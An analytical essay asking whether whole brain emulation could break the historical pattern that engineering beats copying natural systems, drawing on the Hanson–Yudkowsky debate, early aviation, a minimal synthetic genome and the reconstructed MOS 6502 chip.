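# Could brain emulation be the first case where copying a complex natural system pays?

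## What is the rule, and what would brain emulation have to do to break it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular brain as software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic idea as scanning one brain's structure in detail and using the scan to build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. No one has done this for a human, or even convincingly for a worm.

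Brain emulation runs against a pattern in the history of technology. When people have wanted an effect they had seen in nature, they have mostly found the principle behind it and built something different, as aircraft makers did with birds. The rule this suggests is that people get the useful effects of complex natural systems first, and most cheaply, by engineering rather than copying. A working emulation might be the first important exception, but that depends on which part of the rule we mean.

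### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

Brains work through neurons, cells that send electrical signals to one another. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) gives the standard simplified account. A neuron adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold, then fires a brief pulse called a spike. The spike travels down a fibre, the axon, to a synapse, the junction with another neuron. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026).

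A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It can be written as a table in which the entry A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a plus or minus sign if the map distinguishes excitatory from inhibitory connections. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. One of the newest covers more than 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* (September 2026).

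A connectome lacks some of the data an emulation needs. It records the number of synapses between two cells, but not how strongly or quickly each synapse acts, nor the electrical properties of the cells themselves. A modeller has to measure those values, borrow them from the literature or guess. The release of the male fly map prompted a series of online videos in which a "fly brain" played video games. Mineault went through the source code where it was available and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations had no full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one, a rhythm game, admitted that the system was overtrained on a single track and made little use of what the fly "saw".

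### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where a program can imitate another machine closely enough to run that machine's software. Sandberg and Bostrom use it for a one-to-one model that has all the relevant properties of the original. A simulation reproduces only some of the properties, or only the outward results.

They also give a stricter version. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t), rule of change F and output function G. The model simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the outputs agree because the internal workings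 do.

Read literally, the definition is too strict for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference can grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that passed would behave in a way the original might have, though not exactly as it did.

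The practical difference shows up in unfamiliar situations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report having none. The report also specifies that a whole-brain model must include at least 90 per cent of the neurons in the original.

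Brain emulation does not require a copy of every atom. A computer emulator reproduces the contents of memory and the operations on them, but ignores the underlying voltages. Brain emulation depends on a similar shortcut being available. Physicists call this scale separation, which means that larger-scale behaviour can be predicted without modelling every smaller-scale detail.

Emulation has three preconditions:

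- scanning a brain finely enough to capture the information that matters;
- translating the scan into a model, with its cells, connections and parameters filled in;
- running the model at a useful speed, with a body and surroundings for it to act in.

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work differently. They list recordings from living brains as a separate category, because a scan of dead tissue leaves many of the parameters undetermined.

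An emulation can also succeed to different degrees. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, a "functional" emulation need only produce the right kind of basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep. A "species generic" emulation has the full range of human behaviour and learning. An "individual" emulation resembles one particular brain more than it resembles any other. Only the last two matter much for the rule, because reproducing slow-wave sleep would be a scientific achievement but not an effect that anyone was trying to engineer.

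### The exchange of November 2007

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had been writing about emulation for more than a decade. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) described a future in which people learn to model small units of the brain before they can write software with human-level intelligence, and so transfer minds to computers much as programmers port a program to a new machine. In November 2007, Hanson asked on mailing lists for the best evidence that AI would arrive quickly by some other route. He used a rough estimate of how long emulation would take as the starting point for comparison.

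Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered by asking whether there was even one case in which people *first* achieved a useful effect by copying the low-level workings of a living thing, without knowing how those workings produced the effect. His question is preserved in Hanson (2007), *What best evidence for fast AI?*. One example would not have surprised him, but three examples, or a single major one, would have.

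Yudkowsky read history as showing that people eventually come to understand phenomena that once looked mysterious, and that by the time they reproduce them, they are working backwards from the result they want. Cars do not reproduce the biochemistry of horses, nor sonar that of bats. Yudkowsky argued that emulation looks like the easier path because it is easier to picture. Anyone can imagine better microscopes and bigger computers, but it is much harder to imagine discovering how intelligence works, because a person who could imagine the discovery in detail would already have made most of it. How easy each path looks therefore depends on what people know now and is a poor guide to what they will know later. Yudkowsky also asked how a forecaster in the past could have told the rare phenomenon that people would copy blindly from the many they would first understand. The forecaster could not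 have relied on how mysterious the phenomenon seemed, since flight seemed deeply mysterious too.

This is a good argument against one reason for expecting emulation to come first. It does not show that engineering intelligence is easy, and its positive claim relies on the historical record. The roboticist Hans Moravec came closer to giving a mechanism. He expected simulations of animal nervous systems to speed up neuroscience, though not by enough "to win the race", and quoted the maxim "downhill synthesis and uphill analysis" from Valentino Braitenberg, who studied small nervous systems. It means that designing a circuit that behaves in a certain way is usually easier than working out how an existing circuit does it. The maxim counts against emulation only to the extent that emulation requires that kind of analysis, and supporters of emulation deny that it does.

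Yudkowsky predicted only that AI would not *first* arrive through emulation, which is compatible with AI arriving soon or after a very long wait. Similarly, someone in 1880 could not have known whether powered flight would come before 1900, but could reasonably have guessed that the first machines to achieve it would not be mechanical birds.

Hanson conceded the main historical point. "I know of no important cases", he wrote, and he agreed that the lack of biological examples "should give us pause". But people often reproduce non-biological systems in this way when the systems are complex and what matters is how their outputs depend on their inputs. They record music and films and port software. People also copy physical devices, and organisations copy one another's procedures, without fully understanding them. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's examples of cars and dams were irrelevant because nobody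 building them wanted complex computed behaviour. He asked whether anyone had ever really wanted to reproduce the input-output behaviour of complex biological software.

The examples are weak. A recording of a concert repeats one fixed output and cannot respond to a request, so by Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions it is not even a simulation of the orchestra. Ported programs and copied devices do respond to new inputs, but people designed the originals, so somebody once understood them even if the copyist did not. The question is harder to dismiss. A dam has to hold back water, and that specification fits in a sentence. People would want a copied brain to respond as the original would to an open-ended range of situations, and no one can write that specification down. If nobody has tried to copy such a thing before, the lack of successes is weaker evidence against emulation than a string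 of failures would be, but it also means that emulation has no precedent to support it.

Hanson later found a biological case of sorts in artificial ears, which 200,000 people had by the time of his blog post *Signal Mappers Decouple*. These devices reproduce the way the ear turns incoming signals into outgoing ones but leave out nearly all of its physical detail, which shows that a useful replacement can be much simpler than the organ. But they are not what Yudkowsky asked for, because their designers knew what the ear does and built new hardware to do it.

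### Three claims inside the rule

An exception has to be a case of copying, which means reproducing a natural system part by part. Using the natural system itself, as a farmer does when ploughing with an ox, is harnessing. Borrowing an idea from it is inspiration, which is how most artificial neural networks came about. Their designers took the loose notion of connected units from the brain without copying any particular brain. AI designed and trained without a copy of any brain is engineered AI. Even firm opponents of emulation don't object to inspiration. Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, calls looking to the brain for clues a "much more moderate and defensible" idea.

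Tyler's case against emulation also combines two different claims. He argues that other ways of building intelligent machines will arrive well before emulation becomes feasible, and that few people will then want to pursue it. The first claim is about timing, and the second is about whether emulation would be worth having if it came later. Yudkowsky's question combined timing with a different condition. To count, an example had to come first, and its makers also had to lack understanding.

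The **priority claim** is that an engineered device arrives before a copy does. To break it, an emulation would have to deliver some useful effect before any engineered system could. Whether that is possible depends on the effect. If it is general intellectual work, engineered AI is far ahead. Language models already do a good deal of it, while *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that human emulation is unlikely before the mid-2040s without help from far more advanced AI. If the effect is the survival of one person's memories and character, engineered AI is hardly a competitor, and emulation could come first by default. That would be a fairly trivial exception, since any copy is the first thing to resemble its original so closely. A fair test needs an effect that one could describe without mentioning the brain being copied.

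The **understanding claim** is that nobody makes a working copy before understanding why the original works. This requires functional understanding, which is knowing why the organisation of the parts produces what it does, and not just parts-level knowledge of what the components are and how each responds. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that researchers could in principle know every part of a brain and every interaction without seeing how these add up to intelligence. An emulation built from parts-level knowledge alone would break the claim, whenever it was built and whatever it cost. Real cases would be less clear, because Sandberg and Bostrom also accept that the builders would need *some* functional understanding, if only to know which data to collect and how to test the result. In a disputed case, it would be reasonable to count the claim as broken if the builders could not have used what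 they knew to design a system with the same abilities.

The **cost claim** is that a copy, even if possible, costs more than an engineered substitute. An emulation would break it by doing the same work for less, counting a fair share of the cost of scanning and development. If emulation arrived first, there would be no substitute to compare it with, and the cost claim would stay open until engineers produced one. A copy that had been the cheapest option for ten years might then become the more expensive one.

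A brain emulation could break the understanding claim and still fit the other two. Suppose that in 2060 a laboratory scans the brain of a chess teacher who has recently died and runs the resulting model. It recognises former pupils, plays in the teacher's style and makes the teacher's characteristic mistakes in the endgame. The laboratory knows how each type of neuron responds but cannot explain why the whole model plays chess. Engineered programs have by then played better chess on cheap hardware for decades. An investor who used the rule to choose which technology to back would have done well, but a neuroscientist would have been wrong to conclude from it that copying must wait for a theory of the brain.

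## How well does the history of technology support the rule?

Opponents of brain emulation usually start with flight, which is a fair test because inventors spent centuries trying to imitate birds. Flight supports the priority claim about as well as a single case can, but it is much weaker evidence for the understanding claim.

### What aircraft makers took from birds and bats

A bird's flapping wings provide both lift and thrust, and early inventors assumed that a flying machine would need moving wings too. In 1799, according to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, the English experimenter Sir George Cayley instead proposed a fixed wing for lift and a separate source of thrust, a layout that airliners still use.

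As boys, the German engineer Otto Lilienthal and his brother watched storks and built a glider that failed. In 1878 Lilienthal set up a workshop to measure air pressure and lift, because he thought other inventors were guessing. He found that a curved wing works better than a flat one, and drew up a table for calculating the wing area needed to carry a given weight at a given speed. He may have got the idea of a curved wing from birds, but he based the table on his own measurements. From 1891 he flew sixteen gliders, some for more than 750 feet, and steered by swinging his body to shift the centre of gravity. He died in 1896 after one of them stalled fifty feet up.

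Clément Ader, a French electrical engineer, stayed closer to an animal's appearance. His steam-powered *Éole* had wings shaped like a bat's, though a propeller drove it. In October 1890 it hopped 185 feet at a height of eight inches, with no stability. The French government paid for a later Ader machine, which Wright and Wright, in *The Early History of the Airplane*, list as a failure. The National Park Service calls Ader technically the first person to leave the ground in a powered flying machine, so the first powered take-off does belong to a machine with bat-shaped wings. That would weaken the priority claim only if people had wanted an eight-inch hop and the *Éole* were a copy. Ader borrowed the bat's outline but not its way of flying, so the *Éole* is a case of inspiration.

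Wilbur and Orville Wright themselves contributed to the dispute over how much they owed to birds. Wilbur Wright (1900), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, told a fellow experimenter that buzzards regain their balance by twisting their wingtips. When the rear edge of one tip goes up and the other goes down, the bird rolls about the line from its head to its tail. He planned to use the same principle because he thought Lilienthal's method of shifting the pilot's weight was too weak. Wright (1900), in *Observations on Soaring*, also noted that buzzards, which hold their wings in a shallow V, have more trouble in strong winds than hawks and eagles, which hold theirs level. Most designers of the time used the V shape for stability, but the Wrights dropped it.

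Years later Orville said he could think of nothing original that they had learned from birds. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he compared learning flight from birds to learning magic from a magician, because once you know the trick, you notice things you had missed. Wilbur's letter is better evidence than Orville's recollection, since he wrote it three years before the first powered flight. But we can't tell from it whether the buzzards gave him the idea or confirmed one he already had.

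The Wrights used the same principle as birds but built it differently. They twisted their biplane's wings by shifting the upper one against the lower. In free flight the twist sometimes turned the glider the wrong way, because the side whose wings were at the steeper angle met more air resistance and slowed down. They fixed this with a movable vertical rudder, which no bird has.

Their wings came from measurement. The 1901 glider used Lilienthal's curve and nearly twice the wing area of the year before, yet it lifted far less than they had calculated. Designers of the time estimated lift as

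L = k × S × V<sup>2</sup> × C<sub>L</sub>

where S is the wing area, V the speed of the air, C<sub>L</sub> a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k a standard coefficient for air pressure. The Wrights had used 0.005 for k. Wilbur later concluded that 0.0033 was nearer the truth, so the old figure made every lift calculation about 50 per cent too high.

The Wright brothers built two testing machines and measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. Some results looked absurd. A flat square plate was under more pressure at 30 degrees than at 45, contrary to all earlier measurements. They checked this with a weather vane made from two plates set at 80 degrees to each other. According to their tables, the vane could not stay pointed into the wind, and it did swing aside. The brothers credited these laboratory experiments alone with making an early solution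 to the problem of flight possible.

The propeller had no model in nature. The Wright brothers had hoped to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but found that no one understood exactly how screw propellers worked, though ships had used them for a century. After months of argument they developed their own theory, and the propellers they designed from it turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed. On 17 December 1903 their machine flew four times, and the longest flight lasted 59 seconds.

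Crewed machines with flapping wings have since flown as experiments, but no airline uses them. This history supports both the priority claim and the cost claim.

The history of flight doesn't test the understanding claim, which concerns working copies, because nobody had made a working copy of a bird. The Wrights needed to explain wings and propellers, not birds. In 1996, decades after jet travel began, the National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight* still reported that what an animal does when it flies "has remained elusive". The ship's propeller shows that engineers can use a device for a century without a good theory of it, although they had invented that device themselves.

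Flight also differs from brain emulation in scale. A flying machine had to carry a person, so it had to be far bigger than any bird. As boys, the Wrights built larger and larger versions of a toy helicopter and found that the bigger ones flew worse, because doubling the dimensions required eight times the power. A scaled-up bird would have had the same problem. An emulation would have as many neurons as the original brain, so it would not face this obstacle to copying.

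### Dams, kidneys and leaves

Tyler argues that the pattern extends well beyond flight. Nobody scanned a kidney to make a water filter, or a beaver's dam to design the Hoover Dam. Solar panels have little in common with leaves, people dig tunnels differently from moles, and submarines only loosely resemble fish. Yudkowsky gives a similar list of cars, sonar, compasses, suspension bridges and dams.

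All of these fit the priority claim, but some fit it only because nobody was trying to copy anything. A builder who wants to hold back a river has no reason to study beavers in detail. The biologist Steven Vogel (2003), in *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?*, points out that ancient people repeatedly invented things without natural models, including metal tools, baked pots and woven cloth. Engineering was easy enough in such cases that copying never came up, so they aren't evidence of how hard copying would have been.

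The natural and engineered versions in some of these pairs also do different jobs. A solar panel makes electricity, while a leaf makes sugar, so people still rely on leaves for food. The nearest engineered counterpart of a kidney is the dialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood through a membrane. Doctors had dialysis before they could transplant kidneys, which fits the priority claim, but a transplant now usually gives the patient a longer life and costs less over time. This is consistent with the cost claim, because a transplanted kidney is a natural kidney, not a copy. It does show, though, that an engineered substitute is not always the best or cheapest way to do a natural system's job.

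Vogel nevertheless writes that close imitation of nature "has had no glorious history, despite a pervasive mythology to the contrary". One of his reasons is that living things and factories make things so differently that a product that is easy for one to make can be very awkward for the other. This is a good reason to expect copied materials to be expensive, but it applies less clearly to software, because a computer runs copied and original designs in the same way once somebody has written them down.

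### Cases that might break the rule

Engineers could copy spider silk, harness it or take inspiration from it. By Vogel's figures, a kilogram of silk can absorb about 160,000 joules before it breaks, compared with 30,000 for Kevlar. Copying would mean building silk's proteins unit by unit, but industry is bad at making such molecules by the gram, let alone the ton. Harnessing would mean putting the silk genes into another organism so that it makes the protein. Inspiration would mean working out why silk stretches as it does and designing a cheaper fibre with the same property. Vogel prefers inspiration, and would consider harnessing only for buyers who need small quantities or don't mind the price.

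Many of biotechnology's successes come from harnessing natural systems rather than copying them. Brewers made alcohol for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive, and drug companies now use bacteria to make human insulin. Fermentation shows that people can exploit a natural process before they understand it, and for many products it is still cheaper than synthetic chemistry. But it is consistent with all three claims, because the yeast does the work and nobody has built a copy of it. Hiring a person is the equivalent for brains, since the employer uses an existing brain instead of building one.

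Gecko-type adhesives count as inspiration. A gecko's toes carry huge numbers of fine hairs, which split into tips so small that they get very close to a surface. Weak attractions between molecules, called van der Waals forces, then add up to a strong grip. Engineers have made rubbery materials covered in tiny stalks that work in a similar way, and a climbing robot has used them. The stalks imitate only one feature of the gecko, and the engineers knew what that feature was for, so if anything this case supports the understanding claim. Self-cleaning paints based on the lotus leaf are a similar case, and artificial neural networks are a looser one.

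Cochlear implants are engineered hardware, so they aren't an exception to the rule either. People have copied a microprocessor transistor by transistor, which comes closer to an exception, but a microprocessor is not a natural system.

The strongest biological candidate is JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with the smallest genome of any organism that can grow by itself in a rich laboratory medium. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute used synthetic DNA to make a nearly complete copy of the genome of a simple bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*. They put it into a cell of a related species, and the cell lived. This version, JCVI-syn1.0, had 901 genes. The researchers then tried to remove every gene the cell didn't need.

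The researchers first based a theoretical design on existing gene databases, but it failed to produce a living cell, according to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*. They then turned to trial and error. They let a piece of DNA insert itself at random places in the genome, where it disabled whatever gene it landed in, and checked which cells survived. After four rounds, they had sorted the genes into 240 that the cell could not live without, 432 that it could easily spare, and 229 in between. JCVI-syn3.0, which followed in 2016, has 473 genes, of which 438 encode proteins and 35 encode only RNA.

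The cell grew, but it took about three hours to divide, compared with one hour for the wild bacterium. According to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, 149 of its genes, nearly a third of the total, had no known specific function at the time, and 79 of those could not be placed even in a broad category. Ten years later, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, put the share with unknown functions at about 15 per cent. They used computer predictions of protein structure to suggest roles for roughly a quarter of the proteins with unknown functions.

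Researchers failed when they tried to design the genome from knowledge, but succeeded when they kept unexplained parts that the cell died without. This is copying without understanding, at least for the genome, so it is an exception to a strict version of the understanding claim.

The synthetic genome is a much smaller exception than brain emulation would be, because the researchers copied only the genome and relied on a living cell to read the DNA, make the proteins and use them. It's a bit like copying a program you can't follow onto a computer that already runs such programs. Emulation has no such computer, so its builders would have to write the software that turns a scan into behaviour. For that they need to know how the individual parts work, which the genome's builders didn't.

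JCVI-syn3.0 has little bearing on the other two claims. Its copied genome arrived before anyone had designed a cell from first principles, which could be read as a counterexample to the priority claim. But the researchers wanted to learn what life requires, and nobody was racing to engineer a dividing cell. Anyone with a culture dish could already grow dividing bacteria, and the wild bacterium grows faster than JCVI-syn3.0. There is also no engineered cell with which to compare costs.

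### Was copying rare because the tools were missing?

A defender of emulation can reply that the historical record is biased, because until recently nobody could see or build things at the scale needed to copy a natural system in detail. A Victorian engineer could dissect a pigeon but could not examine the proteins in its muscles. On this view, the absence of copies before the late twentieth century is not evidence that copying is a poor approach.

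The history of the minimal genome supports the reply. Biologists sequenced the first complete genomes of free-living organisms in 1995, and fifteen years later the Venter Institute had a cell running on a synthetic genome. Once the tools existed, biologists copied a genome fairly quickly, before they fully understood how it worked.

Tyler's side can accept all of this and use it to explain the rule. If engineering needs cruder tools than copying does, engineering will usually succeed first, and the priority claim holds for the reason the defender gives. I think this is right about priority, and it fits intelligence well, since engineered AI was in wide use before anyone had a convincing emulation of a worm. But it also weakens the historical case for the understanding claim. If people lacked the tools to copy a system without understanding it, their failure to do so is weak evidence that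 it can't be done.

People can become able to copy a natural system before they understand how it works, even though better tools also help them understand it. In the case of the minimal genome, reading and writing DNA became routine while the functions of many essential genes remained unknown. It is uncertain whether the same will happen with brains.

### How the choice of cases sets the odds

It is tempting to turn the record into a probability. The usual formula is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that every case has the same unknown chance p of being an exception, that the cases are independent, and that before looking at any of them we regard every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If s of the first n cases were exceptions, the chance that the next one will be is

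∫p<sup>s+1</sup>(1−p)<sup>n−s</sup> dp ÷ ∫p<sup>s</sup>(1−p)<sup>n−s</sup> dp = (s+1)/(n+2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The answer depends heavily on what one chooses to count, as these made-up tallies show.

| What goes on the list | Cases (n) | Exceptions (s) | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered devices with some natural counterpart | 20 | 0 | 1/22, about 4.5% |
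| A shorter list with more biotechnology, on which two cases pass as exceptions | 10 | 2 | 3/12, or 25% |
| Earlier attempts to reproduce the behaviour of complex biological software | 0 | 0 | 1/2, or 50% |

The last row follows from Hanson's question about whether anyone had ever wanted to reproduce such behaviour. If nobody had, there are no relevant cases, and the formula gives the starting assumption of 50 per cent.

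None of these figures is a measurement, because the cases are not a random sample from the history of technology and there is no natural way to count them. Yudkowsky and Tyler chose theirs to illustrate a pattern, and anyone looking for exceptions will choose differently. Yudkowsky's five devices and Tyler's six make ten in total, since both mention dams, and ten cases without an exception give 1/12, or 8.3 per cent. Splitting flight into gliders, aeroplanes, helicopters and airships adds no evidence, but it raises the count to thirteen and lowers the figure to 6.7 per cent.

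The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Statisticians often use an alternative that gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1, which changes the formula to (s+½)/(n+1). Twenty cases without an exception then give 2.4 per cent, about half of Laplace's answer. Each claim also needs its own tally, because a case such as the minimal genome can count against the understanding claim without counting against the cost claim.

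The most serious problem is the assumption that all the cases share one value of p. The long list is the right one if brains resemble dams in whatever makes copying a bad idea, but otherwise adding more cases won't help.

### A mark visible in advance

This is why Yudkowsky's demand for a way to identify an exception in advance is more useful than any tally. Seeming mysterious is not enough, because flight once did too. Wright and Wright recalled that after the failures of the 1890s, the public put believers in flight in the same class as inventors of perpetual motion.

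Hanson's answer suggests a better sign that copying might be worthwhile, which is that people want the system for complex responses that no short specification covers. Flight would have failed this test in 1880, because an inventor could specify it in a sentence. The minimal genome suggests a second sign, that researchers can read a system's parts faster than they can explain them. A biologist in the 1990s could have seen that this was becoming true of genes, and it may now be becoming true of neurons.

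A forecaster who required both marks would have rejected copying the bird and might have accepted copying the genome. But I chose the marks after seeing how both cases turned out, which is the hindsight Yudkowsky wanted to exclude. Also, a living cell was available to run the genome. Nobody has used these marks to predict a case whose outcome was unknown.

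## Can people copy a brain they do not understand?

Biologists copied a bacterium's genome without knowing what many of its genes did, and the copy worked because a living cell could use it. Supporters of brain emulation think a computer could run a scanned brain in a similar way. If they are right, people could copy a brain without learning why it is intelligent, and the claim that copying requires understanding would be false.

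### Parts and local rules

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, an emulation needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. For a neuron i of type k, such a rule could have the general form

x<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = f<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>(t), s<sub>i</sub>(t))

where x<sub>i</sub> is the state of the cell and s<sub>i</sub> stands for the signals reaching it from other cells. A scan would supply the cells, their types and their connections. Experiments on living tissue would supply the function f for each type. A computer would then apply the rules to every cell, over and over.

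The equation has no term for memory or intelligence. If those abilities come from the cells and their connections, they should appear in the model without anyone adding them. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of coordinated rhythms in the brain, which may help bind the features of a concept together. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct model of those properties will produce them, even if the builders do not know what the rhythms are for.

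In *The Age of Em*, Hanson similarly argues that a brain's signal processing is the sum of its cells' signal processing, so anyone who can emulate the cells can emulate the whole brain at a proportionally larger cost. He expects scientists to take at most a thousand years to understand how individual brain cells handle signals.

Both versions assume that people can learn the local rules. How much they would have to learn depends on the model's level of detail. A model of individual molecules would use well-known physics but need an impossible amount of computing. A model of whole brain regions would need little computing, but its builders would have to know what each region does. Most participants in the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap favoured levels in between, from networks of spiking neurons down to the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of a cell. Copying at these levels replaces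 some understanding with data and computing power, but the modeller still needs a good theory of the neuron.

Even so, as Sandberg and Bostrom accept, builders need some functional understanding to choose their data and test the model.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, gives an example of how researchers can choose the wrong data. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new learns to avoid that food, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Two chemical changes inside certain neurons seem to explain this timing. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. A laboratory that assumed a neuron's response depends only on what happened in the last few seconds would get baffling data from these cells. It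 would be more likely to spot the mistake if it already knew about this kind of learning.

Testing may require even more knowledge. Randal Koene, the neuroengineer who coined the term "whole brain emulation", called the older view "a bit naïve" on the *Brain Inspired* podcast because it assumed that researchers would collect the right data and put them into the right model. To check a model of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, they would need a fairly good idea of how a human hippocampus works. Koene still thought they would not need to fully understand the particular person. They would need to know a great deal about human brains in general, and the scan would supply the details of that person's brain.

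This is a large concession, but it is not enough to support the understanding claim. Knowing what activity to expect from a healthy hippocampus would help a laboratory reject a bad model, but would not by itself enable it to design a memory system from scratch. It is unclear how far builders can get with the first kind of knowledge, and Koene's change of mind suggests that practical work has made the prospects look worse.

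### Running old software on a new machine

Brain emulation is usually compared to running old computer programs. To play a 1980s game on a modern laptop, a programmer can write an emulator for the old processor. The programmer needs to know what each of the processor's instructions does but not how the game works, and the same emulator will run other games for that machine. The rules for neurons correspond to the processor, and the contents of one person's brain correspond to the game.

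Tyler objects that people write emulators only when most of the complexity lies in the software they want to move. If an emulator were more complicated than the game it runs, rewriting the game would be easier. Tyler thinks brains don't meet this condition, because their large-scale structure mostly organises itself out of small-scale parts interacting with the environment. Much of the complexity therefore lies in the parts, which the emulator has to reproduce.

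The objection holds for emulators but may not hold for brains. Tyler names the environment as one of the two main sources of a brain's complexity, and the scan would transfer what a person has learned from it. A rough count of information also supports the analogy. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte, and it has to specify every type of neuron along with the rest of the body. At one byte each, the brain's 170 trillion synapses would fill 170,000 gigabytes. Much of that may be redundant, but the gap is so wide that most of the complexity probably lies in what the scan would transfer.

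A short set of rules can still be very hard to discover. The genome is compact partly because it doesn't have to describe what the cell's chemistry does, but programmers writing a brain emulator would have to describe it. Programmers writing a game emulator, by contrast, can usually look up the processor's instructions in a manual.

Tyler also points out that a brain has no natural split between the program and the machine that runs it. Loading a new game leaves a processor unchanged, whereas learning alters the cells that do the processing. Builders therefore cannot copy a person's "software" without the biology. They can still try to copy both together, as the roadmap proposes, but that is a bigger job than the analogy suggests.

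### A processor copied from photographs

One machine, the MOS 6502 microprocessor, has been through nearly the whole process, from scan to working copy. The chip dates from 1975, and versions of it ran the Apple II, the BBC Micro and the Atari 2600 games console. Thirty-five years later its original paper designs were long gone, according to Russ Cox's *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* (2011), though one of his readers suspected that companies still had the information and kept it private. Programmers knew the chip's instructions well, but the public did not know how its physical components carried them out.

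In *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) describe how they recovered the circuit. They photographed the surface of a chip under a microscope, stripped the chip down to the lowest layer of silicon and photographed it again. They lined up the two sets of photographs and traced the outline of every feature in each layer. They then used simple geometric rules to turn the outlines into a circuit. For example, a strip of one material crossing a strip of another forms a transistor, a tiny electrical switch. This gave them a list of 3,510 transistors and the connections between them, which is in effect the chip's connectome.

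The team that traced the 6502 chip made only eight errors in more than 20,000 components and corrected them all as they worked, so the model was correct as soon as the tracing was finished. An earlier project on a different chip had worked from tables instead of images and needed a long and difficult search for faults.

According to the project's website, Visual6502, the tracing and photography took one person about six weeks of spare time. The simulation program took two others many months, but it also worked for a second chip, the one that connected the Atari to a television. The team could run real Atari games by simulating both chips together. Tyler agrees that an emulator is worth building in a case like this, where the rule for a transistor is simple, most of the complexity is in the wiring, and the same program can run more than one circuit.

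### What the working copy did not explain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on the simulated 6502, a system that people already understood. They treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike, and the start-up of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three kinds of behaviour. They had the complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every moment, which no one can do with a human brain.

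They disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to some games but not others. Transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, so none is specialised for Donkey Kong. But a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have claimed to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor" from these results.

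The other methods also found patterns that were real but misleading:

- Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though the examples Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it.
- An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, though the chip physically has only one.
- Average activity in different regions showed rhythms like those of a brain, but they were by-products of the computation.
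- A test of whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's found some true influences and missed others.
- A method that reduced the activity of the whole chip to six signals picked out its clock, which is correct but explains little about how it computes.

An engineering student learns that a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. None of the analyses recovered that description. Jonas and Kording conclude that these methods would not explain a brain even with unlimited data.

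The same result is encouraging for emulation. The copy worked perfectly, but the researchers could not use it to gain functional understanding, at least by these methods. The team that built the copy never needed those analyses. People can therefore have parts-level knowledge of a real information processor without functional understanding of it, as Sandberg and Bostrom say.

Despite this failure, people can understand at least part of the chip's circuit by other methods. Cox reports that the programmer Michael Steil used the recovered circuit to explain several of the chip's undocumented features. Steil already knew how people design processors and what to look for. Neuroscientists have no comparable knowledge of how brains are organised, so they might find a working emulation much harder to interpret.

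### Where the chip stops resembling a brain

The 6502 was easy to copy for reasons that mostly don't apply to brains. Jonas and Kording say the reconstruction depended on knowing how a transistor responds to its inputs, and that neurons are "vastly more complex".

| | MOS 6502 | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 3,510 transistors | About 86 billion neurons |
| Kinds of part | One | Hundreds of types of neuron |
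| Response of each part | Known and exact | Partly known and noisy |
| What an image reveals | Enough to work out the circuit's behaviour | Connections, but not all the properties of each cell |
| Effect of use on the circuit | None | Learning changes it |

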